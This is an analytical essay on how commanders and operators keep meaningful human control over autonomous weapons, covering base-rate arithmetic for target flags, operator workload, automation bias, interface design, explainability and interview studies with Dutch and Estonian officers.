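Commanders can reduce the expected harm from an autonomous weapon without improving its software, by choosing when, where and how to use it. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical munition that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The commander could launch it at night, when the buses are empty, keep it 500 feet away from schools and fit a smaller warhead. But this plan relies on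 peacetime habits, and in a war families may flee by bus at night.

Deception is harder to reduce. An enemy can park decoys beside the road, jam signals or drive military vehicles among civilian ones. Schraagen notes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) that small changes to an image can fool recognition software that uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Testers can try known tricks, and reconnaissance may reveal some decoys, but neither helps much against a trick that the enemy invents after seeing the weapon in use.

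Software cannot recover details that the sensor does not detect. Two lorries of the same size with the same engine may look identical in a heat sensor's image, even if one belongs to an army and the other to a farmer. Dust, rain and distance reduce the detail further. Before launch, the commander can wait for a clearer day or choose a weapon with a different sensor.

The software may also fail on inputs that the sensor has recorded correctly. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen compares military AI with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona. The cars then struggled with broken traffic lights and pigeons on the road. The gap between a demonstration and real use is even wider in war, because learning software needs plentiful data and stable conditions. More testing in realistic conditions narrows the gap, and Schraagen recommends increasing the number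 of test scenarios as the risk rises. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, its behaviour can drift from what the testers saw. A commander can avoid that problem by refusing to use such a weapon.

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about the surroundings from uncertainty about the software. Nobody can know in advance what a drone will meet while it maps a network of tunnels, but the same would be true of a soldier. It matters more whether people can predict how the drone will respond to each thing it might meet. For the munition over the road, a commander needs to know whether its responses can be predicted and also needs a good estimate of the traffic.

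Finally, a commander may lack facts that someone else has. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI system that another country developed. When the commander asks whether it has been thoroughly tested, the experts say yes, but the tests may not have resembled the coming battle, and there may be no time to explain the system. A good briefing can remove much of this uncertainty before launch, but *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that there are no clear guidelines on how much a commander has to understand.

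### How often a flag is right

Even a commander who has read all the test results can easily misjudge them. Suppose that 100 vehicles an hour use a road and 5 of them are military. The weapon flags a vehicle when it registers a match with its target profile, and it flags 95% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. On average, only half of the flagged vehicles are military, because far more civilian vehicles use the road, but a commander might conclude that 95% of them are.

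It is right half the time. In an average hour the weapon flags 4.75 military vehicles (95% of 5) and 4.75 civilian ones (5% of 95). In general, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of military vehicles that the weapon flags and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. Of all passing vehicles, a fraction *sb* are military and flagged, and a fraction *f*(1 − *b*) are civilian and flagged. So:

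share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| | Right flags an hour | Wrong flags an hour | Share right | Time to check them all, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road as described | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% | 47.5 minutes |
| False alarms halved, to 2.5% | 4.75 | 2.4 | 67% | 36 minutes |
| A road where half the vehicles are military | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95% | 250 minutes |

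Halving the false alarms might take engineers years, and it raises the share from 50% to 67%. Using the same weapon on a road near the front, where half the traffic is military, raises the share to 95%. The commander's choice of place can therefore matter more than a large technical improvement.

The munition in the example dives into the first vehicle it flags, so its one strike is as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one. Cutting the mission from two hours to twenty minutes barely changes this. At 9.5 flags an hour, there is still about a 96% chance that it will flag something within twenty minutes, and that flag is no more reliable than a later one. A short mission protects against changes in the traffic after launch, such as civilians suddenly fleeing, but it doesn't make flags more reliable if few of the vehicles were military to begin with.

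The same reasoning applies to the munition that mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, slightly more than half of the objects it flagged would be buses, even though it detects 99% of armoured vehicles.

These figures rest on several simplifications:

- Every military vehicle is a lawful target, although a military ambulance is not.
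- The weapon performs on the road exactly as it did in tests. If dusk tripled the false alarms to 15%, only a quarter of the flags would be right.
- The commander knows the base rate. If it could be anything from 2% to 10%, the share of right flags could be anything from 28% to 68%.
- Errors fall evenly on all civilian vehicles. In practice a weapon might never flag a small car and nearly always flag one model of minibus. On a road with many of those minibuses, the average would be badly misleading.

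### How many flags a person can check

One remedy is to have an operator check each flag before the weapon strikes. The operator's workload would be the same whether they approved each strike, which would turn the weapon's software into a decision-support system, or vetoed strikes that the weapon would otherwise carry out.

Suppose a check takes five minutes, because the operator has to study the video, compare it with intelligence and perhaps call a nearby unit. The road's 9.5 flags an hour would then take 47.5 minutes to check. Two such roads would need 95 minutes of checking an hour, so one person could not supervise both. Even one road is too much if the flags arrive at random. The operator would still be busy with an earlier flag about four times in five when a new one arrived, and by a standard queueing formula, the new flag would wait 9.5 minutes on average before the check began.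 A lorry moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel more than six kilometres in that time.

The road with the most reliable flags also creates the most work, since 50 flags an hour would occupy more than four people. A commander might reasonably accept quicker checks there. The calculation assumes that operators never rest or make mistakes, so real staffing needs would be higher.

The designer's choice of default determines what happens to flags that nobody reaches, so a commander has to ask which default applies. Two roads like the first produce 19 flags an hour, and one operator can check at most 12. If the weapons need approval, the other seven vehicles drive on, and some military targets escape. If the weapons attack unless someone objects, and there are enough munitions in the air, they hit all seven vehicles, three or four of which are civilian.

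### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Adding an operator helps only if the operator actually checks the machine's output. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a flagged lorry even though the video shows mattresses tied to its roof. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. An operator might fail to press the stop button when an ambulance drives into the path of a diving munition, because no warning sounded.

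The bias can build up gradually in people trying to do their job well. When the machine is right many times in a row, checking takes effort and seems to find nothing, so the operator checks less carefully. Errors that a careful check would have caught now go unnoticed, which makes the machine's record look better than it is and gives the operator even less reason to check.

Displayed confidence can speed this up. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) considers a screen that shows an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% consists of, and whether the screen should show "87% certainty" or "13% uncertainty".

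The reliability of a weapon's flags also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of vehicles that are military. Suppose that the developers tested the weapon on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. In that test 95% of its flags were right, so they programmed the screen to show "95%" beside each flag. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, only half of its flags would be right, but the operator would still see "95%". A better display would let the commander enter an estimate of that share and would show a range instead of one number. Puscas reports studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it.

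A preselected "approve" button makes agreement the easiest action. Prominent advice draws operators' attention before they have looked at the evidence, so designers can make the advice less prominent or show information about the vehicle without a recommendation. Organisations can train people on cases where the machine is wrong and tell them they will have to account for their decisions.

Reviews of measures against automation bias come mostly from civilian work. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review research on over-reliance and its implications for explainable AI, and name health care, law and public administration as fields where the problem is critical. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* uses a bowtie analysis, which diagrams a hazard's causes, its consequences and the barriers against both.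 It covers measures taken during design and after a system is in use, and proposes that future research evaluate them quantitatively. Commanders can therefore find sensible measures, but much less evidence about how far each would reduce errors in a military headquarters. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on how organisations carry out oversight, because that affects how well it works.

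All of this research concerns people who receive advice about a particular case, such as a patient's scan or a benefit claim. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon may well trust the developer's test score too much. This resembles automation bias, but the studies did not measure overtrust in test scores.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. People see a machine make an obvious error and stop using it, even where it would do better than they would. Puscas calls the broader problem under-trust. On the road with few military vehicles, half the weapon's flags are wrong, so an operator is sensible to doubt every one. On the road near the front, 95% of the same weapon's flags are right because the traffic is different, and an operator who dismisses most of them out of habit lets real targets through.

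A high rate of false alarms therefore encourages aversion, which can persist after the conditions that justified it have changed. Designers can reduce the number of alerts by making the target profile stricter, but the weapon will then miss more targets. They can also group repeated flags on the same vehicle and let operators record why they rejected a flag, so that a unit does not judge the weapon solely on a short period of poor performance.

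### Vigilance and situation awareness

People are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. Over a remote track with one vehicle an hour, the same weapon would produce a flag about once every ten and a half hours. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay alert in such conditions. Selecting attentive people and training them help, but error rates still rise with long periods of repetitive supervision.

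An alert rate can be too low as well as too high. A British defence ministry report that Puscas cites suggests asking operators to search for defined objects and to explore boundaries or anomalies. An interface can also prompt them to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher in the field, told Puscas that the real solution is to give operators meaningful tasks. This is more demanding than adding prompts, since an operator can dismiss a prompt with a tap without paying attention to the system.

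Situation awareness, which Endsley divides into three levels, depends first on attention. At the first level, people perceive the elements around them, such as a flagged lorry, a bridge and a bus. At the second, they understand what these elements mean together, for instance that the lorry and the bus will reach the bridge at the same time. At the third, they project what will happen, for instance that a strike in forty seconds would hit both. An operator can still see every object on the screen but stop understanding how they relate or what will happen next.

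Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when it fails. Researchers call a related pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. The more a task is automated, the more performance drops when the automation fails. If a weapon errs only once a year, its operator may never have had to stop it before.

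A stop control works only if there is enough time to use it. Someone has to notice the problem, understand it and decide, the command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to respond. If these steps take thirty seconds in total and the munition's dive takes fifteen, the stop button offers no control over the dive. Patriot missile crews in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Designers can give operators a real chance to intervene by making the munition circle for a fixed period after it flags a vehicle, showing the time remaining, and making the munition break off if it loses contact. However, some targets will escape while it circles.

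The 2023 version of the American directive requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, to provide "transparent feedback on system status", and to have clear procedures for turning functions on and off (quoted in Wood, 2026). Puscas warns that people can mistake "readily understandable" for simple. A tidy screen may hide complexity without reducing it, and many cognitive engineers think it usually does. Puscas prefers three more specific properties from work by Matthew Johnson and colleagues. People should be able to observe a system's status, predict its behaviour and direct it.

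Even the best live display comes too late to help if nobody can recall the munition after launch. A planning screen could help by showing the expected traffic, the range of possible strikes and the conditions that the testers never tried.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when reliance matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. This is difficult even with a machine that never changes, because its reliability varies with the traffic, the light and the enemy. Puscas reports a warning from research on cars that crashes happen when drivers believe the car is more automated than it is at that moment. The danger seems greatest between partial and high automation. A weapon that needs approval only some of the time could cause similar confusion, so its interface should make the current mode unmistakable.

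People calibrate trust through feedback, and commanders may get very little. When a loitering munition strikes, it destroys itself and the evidence of what it hit. If nobody inspects the wreck, a civilian van may go into the log as a military vehicle, and the next commander will plan with a record that overstates the weapon's accuracy. Regular inspection of strike sites would correct this, as would test-range launches under the conditions expected in use.

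Systems that learn are harder still to judge, because the operator's understanding, the facts on the ground and the software's model all change at once. Some designers want the interface to adapt as well, and to prompt the operator for input when the system meets something it cannot classify. This could reduce both over-trust and aversion, but the operator would get no prompt when the model misclassifies something with high confidence.

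Puscas drew on published research and interviews with eight experts. Much of the evidence comes from cars, aviation and other automated systems. The evidence identifies the ways supervision tends to fail, but it cannot show how often a trained military crew would fail in those ways.

### Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

If one tired operator cannot supervise well, designers can divide the work differently. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people must make all moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. The work comes from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Schraagen also works.

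They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control leaves time to think but relies on older information, while real-time control draws on fresh information but often leaves too little time. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

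To help designers they draw up a set of reusable "team design patterns". The main ones work as follows, with a surveillance drone as the example:

- **Deciding beforehand.** A person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule throughout the mission. Several people at different levels may set such rules.
- **Taking over.** A person watches the drone, notices civilians and takes the decision about its height. The person must be available and know the situation well enough.
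- **Deciding beforehand and again at the end.** A person sets the rules and also makes the final decision with current information.
- **Machine recognition.** The drone detects that a situation is morally sensitive and hands the decision to a person.
- **Artificial morality.** The drone makes the moral decision itself with a computational model of values. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this technology as being in its infancy, and some people consider it incompatible with meaningful human control.

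A commander could decide beforehand that the munition over the road must not strike near the bridge. Taking over would require a video link and an operator with time to use it. The munition could also use machine recognition to break off whenever it detected people beside a vehicle, but the detector would miss some people and raise some false alarms. The share of its warnings that were correct would depend on how often people were beside vehicles, just as the share of correct flags depends on a base rate.

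The hardest problem is deciding when a machine merely carries out a human decision. van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo does, because people chose the target before it left the ship. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks any contact it classifies as a threat. They leave experts to judge where the boundary lies, based on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. The munition over the road seems closest to the mine. It carries out the commander's decision to attack military vehicles when it hits a troop carrier, but it is hard to say whose decision it has carried out if it hits a baker's van.

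In a first design study, eight soldiers walked through a search-and-rescue mission on a treadmill in virtual reality, alongside an unarmed robot shaped like a dog. Several soldiers valued human control but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The first finding led the team to add a limit on communication load to the next design. A study with eight people and an unarmed robot can reveal a design flaw, but it cannot show how soldiers would supervise weapons.

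### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen goes further and argues that people should exercise control mainly before a weapon is activated. The term "bounded autonomy" is modelled on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly only within a simplified picture of the world. Under David Kaber's definition, which Schraagen uses, a fully autonomous machine would have to sustain itself in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. No weapon does all of this. Each works within a simplified model of its surroundings and within limits that people have set.

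Schraagen separates "platform autonomy", a weapon's capacity to select and attack targets on its own, from "mission autonomy", deciding what the weapon should do and under what constraints. Despite its name, mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds, including designers, testers, lawyers and planners. One operator deciding under extreme time pressure at the end of that process adds little. For moving targets that emerge during a mission, Schraagen cites Missy Cummings's proposal to replace human control with certification, which would require rigorous tests to show that the weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances.

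This fits the road example in one respect, where the choice of road made more difference than a large technical improvement. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) also describes human agency as extending across a system's whole life, from before development to reviews after use, though it lists twelve concerns that people would have to settle along the way.

But Schraagen also concludes that loitering munitions do not differ in kind from guided missiles, since people program the target parameters of both. This overlooks the base rate, which is the share of lawful targets among the things a weapon can hit. When an officer aims a missile at a building that analysts have studied for weeks, that share is close to one. When a weapon searches for a class of targets, the share depends on what is on the road that day. This also makes certification difficult,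 because a weapon that outperforms soldiers in one mixture of traffic may not do so in another.

The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control at the time of programming does not amount to control when the weapon selects a target. Schraagen replies that if control did not carry over from one to the other, then the testing was inadequate and commanders would not accept the weapon. Yet Schraagen acknowledges in the same chapter that test conditions may not represent the battle and that surprise is always present, so testing cannot guarantee what the reply requires. Bounded autonomy is a good account of where people can exercise control, but it does not establish that the control will be enough.

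Wood uses a smart thermostat to illustrate the argument that a machine can extend its user's will. The thermostat learns to keep its owner comfortable. The owner sets it in the morning and later puts on a thick sweater, so it cools the room, which harms a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood argues that the thermostat was always under control and that the owner forgot about the colleague. A commander, however, may think carefully about using an autonomous weapon on a road and still not know what will drive along it.

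### The dispute over explainability

Many newer systems use deep learning, in which layered networks of artificial neurons detect patterns in large datasets. The Forge's *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an Australian defence article, contrasts this with traditional software, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Even the developers may not know why such a network flagged one lorry and ignored another. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a factor in responsible use, and arguably a commander should not launch a weapon whose choices nobody can explain.

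Wood disputes much of this. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and a close-in gun that reacts to a missile's speed and heading needs no special explanation. For the rest, users need to know when the weapon will work and when it will not. If a weapon attacks without supervision, no operator can read its explanations during the attack. A list of every possible explanation before launch would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the factor that mattered.

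Operators of supervised weapons can read the system's explanations, but these may mislead them. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system highlights the parts of a photograph that led to its classification. The highlighted areas that support "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those that support "transverse flute". An operator who saw only the husky explanation might find it convincing. Wood also fears that armies would treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone with general training could move from one system to another. Wood would rather have operators train closely with a particular system, much as a handler gets to know a working animal.

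Puscas shares several of these worries. Explanations can reinforce a wrong idea of how the system works, persuade people to trust outputs they should check, and take up time in combat. Another danger is that the operator of a perfectly explainable system would take all the blame for its errors.

Separating explanation from transparency reduces the disagreement. An explanation gives reasons for what a system has done, while a transparent display shows what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Schraagen cites a review of 17 experiments that found promising effects of transparency on situation awareness and performance without extra mental workload. An operator with ten seconds to decide probably needs transparency more than an explanation.

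Wood also accepts that explanations help engineers to design systems and find faults. The argument is weakest where it sharply separates those engineers from the people who use the weapon. Test results can support predictions about conditions like those in the tests. A commander considering a road where the weapon has not been tested needs some reason to expect it to behave there as it did before, and knowing which features the software relies on can provide one. Suppose engineers discover that the model relies heavily on canvas covers to identify military lorries. They may not be able to retrain it before the mission, but they can include the finding in the briefing, and the commander can keep the munition away from a road where farmers drive canvas-covered lorries to market.

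## What interviews with officers and specialists show

A briefing about canvas covers is useful only if the commander understands it and acts on it. Interviews can help show how officers think about such briefings, including the reasons for their views, the words they use, and worries that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. They cannot show how common a view is across an army. They are also a poor guide to behaviour under fire, because someone explaining a decision in an office has time to think and knows that a researcher is taking notes.

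### Twelve specialists compare eight systems

People from different fields may not mean the same thing by control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) used a method from psychology to study this in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems using repertory grids*. Between March and May 2024 they interviewed twelve people in the Netherlands and Australia for two hours each: three philosophers, four human factors specialists, four specialists in engineering and AI, and one military specialist. With only one military specialist and no category for lawyers, the results describe researchers' vocabulary much better than officers'.

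The interviewers described eight systems, some real and some imaginary:

- a car
- a Reaper drone with two remote operators
- an anti-radar loitering munition
- a mini drone that hunts one person by their face
- a robot that follows typed instructions
- a robot teammate out of science fiction
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet
- a program that spreads propaganda on social media

The loitering munition closely resembles the one over the road. Someone enters a radar signature before launch, and the munition then circles for up to two hours without a link that would let anyone stop it.

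The repertory grid technique, which George Kelly introduced in 1955, lets people compare things in their own terms. The interviewer names three things and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. In the practice round, a participant might pair a cat with a dog rather than an elephant because cats and dogs make suitable pets. "Suitable as a pet" and "not suitable as a pet" become the two ends of a scale, called a construct. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until the participant has no new constructs to add. The participant then rates every animal on each construct from one to five. For the real systems, one specialist proposed the moment of control as a construct, and rated it as continuous for the Reaper and before launch for the mini drone.

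The twelve specialists produced 156 constructs. The researchers sorted 111 of them by hand into seventeen common constructs, each raised by at least two people. Another 26 each came from only one person, and the researchers set the other 19 aside as unclear. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the ratings, averaged over the eight systems. A spread of zero would mean that everyone who used the construct gave each system the same score. Some counts exceed twelve because some people raised the same idea several times in different words.

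| Construct | Scale | Times raised | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic to kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous to "set and forget" | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual to physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard to easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop to out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
| Military status | Military to civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
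| Situation awareness | Human needs much to little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Distance from operator to system | Close to far | 6 | 0.7 |
| Command abstraction | Precise to open instructions | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal to lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive to sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Little to much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of the team or not | 3 | 2.1 |
| Regulation | Low to high | 3 | 0.6 |
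| Predictability of environment | Predictable to unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Abortability | Always to a very limited window | 2 | 0.6 |

The specialists raised autonomy more than anything else, but they differed widely on how much of it each system had. They agreed far more on the timing of control. If this holds beyond these twelve people, experts should give an officer much the same answer about when somebody can still intervene, but may disagree about how autonomous a munition is. The striking figure for team membership rests on only three sets of ratings.

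The specialists shared few constructs. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of constructs both had used by the number at least one had used. The average was about 0.18, roughly the score for two people who each named ten constructs and had three in common. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had applied this measure to a repertory grid study before, so they could not say whether 0.18 is unusually low.

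The published results report disagreement for each construct but not for each field, so they do not show whether the engineers disagreed mostly with the philosophers or with one another.

The counts are also a poor measure of importance. The interviewers asked how systems differ, and people naturally mention whatever distinguishes the cases in front of them. Embodiment came up eleven times, probably because two of the eight systems are purely software. The predictability of the environment, on which many accounts of control depend, came up only twice, but that doesn't mean specialists think it hardly matters.

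The researchers supplied one construct, asking every participant to rate how morally permissible each system was. On average, participants rated the propaganda program least permissible and the mini drone second least, though ratings varied widely. Taken as a whole, the ratings of the mini drone and the anti-radar munition were similar. Some specialists nevertheless considered the mini drone highly immoral because face recognition is unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between the two weapons. The ICRC wants the law to distinguish weapons aimed at people, like the mini drone, from weapons aimed at objects, like the anti-radar munition. Participants often said that before they could judge, they needed to know how an algorithm had been tested and under what conditions people would use it, which a commander also needs to know.

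#### The design map

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince then arranged fifteen of the constructs in a map for designers. Six are functional requirements, which follow from the problem or from what the people involved want to achieve. Six are design requirements, which an engineer can choose, and three are derived requirements, which follow from those choices. Lines on the map show the dependencies between them. For example, a covert mission must minimize radio transmissions, so the system needs more autonomy. The operator of a highly autonomous system then needs less situation awareness because the operator has no real-time role.

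The map could help a designer notice that a decision about radio silence is also a decision about human control, but it depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, as they acknowledge. The example starts with "visibility", which is not among the seventeen common constructs. Its last step also leaves out Endsley's automation conundrum, which predicts that such an operator will be slow to notice when something goes wrong.

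### Oversight in the Dutch army

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, adds the views of officers in the Royal Netherlands Army. It draws on eleven interviews and three policy documents, with all data collected in April and May 2025. The interviewees were four commanders involved in innovation or autonomy, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose contribution came from a related study. Several had more than one role, including a captain who also builds AI models. Schipper chose them for their expertise, so they probably know much more about autonomy than the average Dutch officer.

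The thesis examines the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Verdiesen and colleagues published in 2021. The framework is a grid of nine cells, with three periods (before, during and after use) along one side and three layers (the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern it) along the other. A cell without a working mechanism marks a gap in control.

#### Before use

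Interviewees treated the legal review of new weapons as the main safeguard before use, and several doubted that it could keep up with software. One said the army would not buy a system whose maker could not demonstrate explainability or traceability. An expert from TNO said that a review must define the conditions in which soldiers may use the weapon, but policy on those conditions was still unfinished. A software update can in effect turn a weapon into a different system that nobody has tested, and Schipper found no formal rule for when an update requires a new review. One idea under discussion was to train legal advisers in operational units to do quick reviews on the spot.

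The army also has too little data to train a recognition model fully and still have enough separate examples to test it. Interviewees did not know where to set the threshold for attack. One asked whether a system should fire at a recognition score of 97% or only at 99%, and another asked what a score of 0.95 means.

A military programmer pointed out that nobody measures how well soldiers identify enemy vehicles either: "There are no metrics for that." This is a problem for Cummings's proposal to certify weapons that outperform people in similar circumstances, because an army cannot show that a munition is better than its soldiers at telling a troop carrier from a lorry if it has never measured how well the soldiers do it.

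The Ukrainian commander raised the problem of access to target libraries, which help weapons recognise targets. Competing manufacturers are reluctant to share their libraries, and armed forces may keep their own secret from the civilian companies that develop most of the systems. A commander could therefore be relying on a target profile built from data that nobody in the chain of command has seen.

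#### During use

Dutch forces plan strikes through a targeting cycle. Staff identify and select a target, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and check the legality, then attack and evaluate the result. This can take weeks or months for a planned strike. In an ambush, a more junior officer has to make the legal judgement quickly and with much less information. Several interviewees thought that no machine could decide how much civilian harm a target justifies, because people base that judgement on experience and the circumstances.

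A former officer who now works in the drone industry described how a commander might delegate part of the cycle anyway. The commander specifies the area, the time and the targets, and can require a report and human approval first. The weapon may decide for itself only within this "ring of obligations". If its confidence in an identification is too low, it does not attack, and it refers the case to a person if it has a connection. Another interviewee objected that the weapon might misidentify something with high confidence.

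A legal policymaker used a diagram of autonomy against the complexity of the surroundings, and wanted stricter rules as either increased. On that view, a ship's Goalkeeper gun can reasonably work by itself on the open sea, where there are few civilians, but a system near a city needs closer supervision.

Another worry was "last mile" autonomy, in which a drone flies the final stretch to its target without a radio link, so that jamming cannot stop it. This does not make the drone an autonomous weapon if a person has already picked the target. But a legal policymaker expected the next manufacturer to offer two miles and the one after that three, and asked at what point the army would refuse. The distance matters less than whether the drone starts searching for its own target.

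#### After use

Dutch commanders write an after-action report following every engagement. Sometimes investigators also assess the damage, from images or by visiting the site, and military police forward reports of weapon use to the public prosecutor. Interviewees said that loyalty can distort these reports, because a soldier may feel that telling the truth means turning in a comrade. After the Dutch air strike on Hawija in Iraq, the first reports listed the collateral damage as "none" when "unknown" would have been accurate.

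Some interviewees expected autonomous systems to make strikes easier to investigate, because a system can record its sensor data and actions, and investigators can replay the mission in a simulator. A loitering munition destroys its own record when it strikes, so they suggested sending a second drone to watch. That drone would at least show whether the munition hit a troop carrier or a civilian van.

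#### Where the framework fell short

Schipper found the gaps that Verdiesen and colleagues had predicted for the period of use. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, no independent body monitors it and its users have no continuing control over its behaviour. Schipper also found a less expected weakness in the technical cell before use, where engineers are supposed to turn legal principles into testable requirements. The other cells depend on the engineers' success. If nobody knows what a confidence score means on a real battlefield, lawyers cannot set sensible limits and commanders cannot learn when to rely on the weapon.

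Verdiesen and colleagues had proposed a supplement, the Glassbox Framework, which checks a system's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. Schipper thinks this works for rules about visible behaviour. An observer can verify that a munition stayed over its stretch of road and struck within its two hours, but can't tell from this whether it would have distinguished a troop carrier from an ambulance on the same chassis. Schipper argues that to know this, the army needs evidence of how reliably the software classifies things in the conditions at hand.

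The thesis is a useful account of how one army's procedures and an oversight framework fit together, but it is not a field trial. The weapons were not yet fully operational in the Dutch army, so most interviewees described what they expected to happen. Classified details were unavailable, and Schipper did all the coding alone.

The interviews don't fully support the conclusion that autonomy endangers every stage of oversight. Much of that conclusion assumes neural networks that nobody can interpret. The military programmer instead described systems built from explicit if-then rules, whose decisions an investigator can reconstruct step by step, and thought this might even be more ethical than relying on a soldier's memory.

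### Estonian officers before the war in Ukraine

Estonian officers were sceptical about the machines for more practical reasons. In *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, Pekarev (2024) reports eighteen interviews with fourteen officers (second lieutenant to lieutenant general), two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a guide of 21 main questions. Ten interviewees had no thorough understanding of robotics or AI, and the other eight had some familiarity with unmanned ground vehicles.

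Most interviewees accepted that autonomous systems were coming, but many, especially senior officers, doubted the systems would be reliable or practical. The doubters expected them to need more people than conventional forces do, which is consistent with the number of people needed to check flags. They would rather have spent the money on conventional equipment. Nearly all interviewees doubted that a machine could identify targets properly, because fighters mix with civilians and camouflage paint can defeat face recognition.

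The interviews took place between July and September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev notes that drones had become an accepted part of conventional war by 2024, so the preference for conventional equipment may no longer hold. The doubts about identification are less likely to have changed, since fighters still hide among civilians.

A more basic problem is that the interviewers, to avoid steering the answers, left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged people to treat them as synonyms. One officer may have been thinking of a vehicle that attacks by itself and another of a program that only recommends targets. The interviews are therefore good evidence of general attitudes toward military AI but weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. The researchers also came from the Estonian Military Academy and were working on a European project to develop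 unmanned ground vehicles, which may have made some officers more careful about what they said.

### Predictability, for the commander and for the enemy

Dutch interviewees linked predictability to accountability. One said that nobody can hold a person accountable for a failure that person could not have foreseen. Kwik and the ICRC reach much the same position through legal analysis.

Those accounts tend to leave out a problem raised in the interviews: if-then rules make a weapon easier for its commander to predict, but an enemy who works out the rules can predict it too. If the munition over the road breaks off whenever it detects people beside a vehicle, the enemy can protect each lorry by having someone walk alongside it. A neural network may be harder to manipulate in this way, but the programmer feared that it might suddenly do something nobody wanted. Dutch interviewees preferred to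 use networks for recognising objects and fixed rules for deciding whether to fire. That makes the second step predictable, but the network can still mistake a lorry for a tank, and the weapon will then follow its rules and attack the lorry.

Nearly all the officers and specialists interviewed said that surroundings matter, and they described the sea as the easiest setting for autonomous weapons and towns as the hardest. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same policy papers and attend the same conferences. It still gives survey designers a reason to ask about particular places rather than about autonomous weapons in general.

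### Time to decide

Much of the debate about time concerns seconds, but *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision that went wrong over a much longer period. In the essay, written for the Modern War Institute, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos recalls leading a platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded another, who nearly lost their eyesight.

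Ramos's essay is testimony rather than research. It gives one officer's memory of a single event, seventeen years later, and argues for a position. No machine chose the target in that event. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that a person must make the decision to kill in close combat on the ground. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped. Such AI would be a decision-support system.

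The story fits that conclusion only in part. By Ramos's account, all the information pointed the same way, so software working from the same sources might have produced the same answer as everyone else. To reach a different conclusion, it would have needed more information, such as the exact positions of friendly troops. The reports also may not have been independent. If the snipers and the machine gunners were watching the same figures after hearing the same warning, the second report added little to the first.

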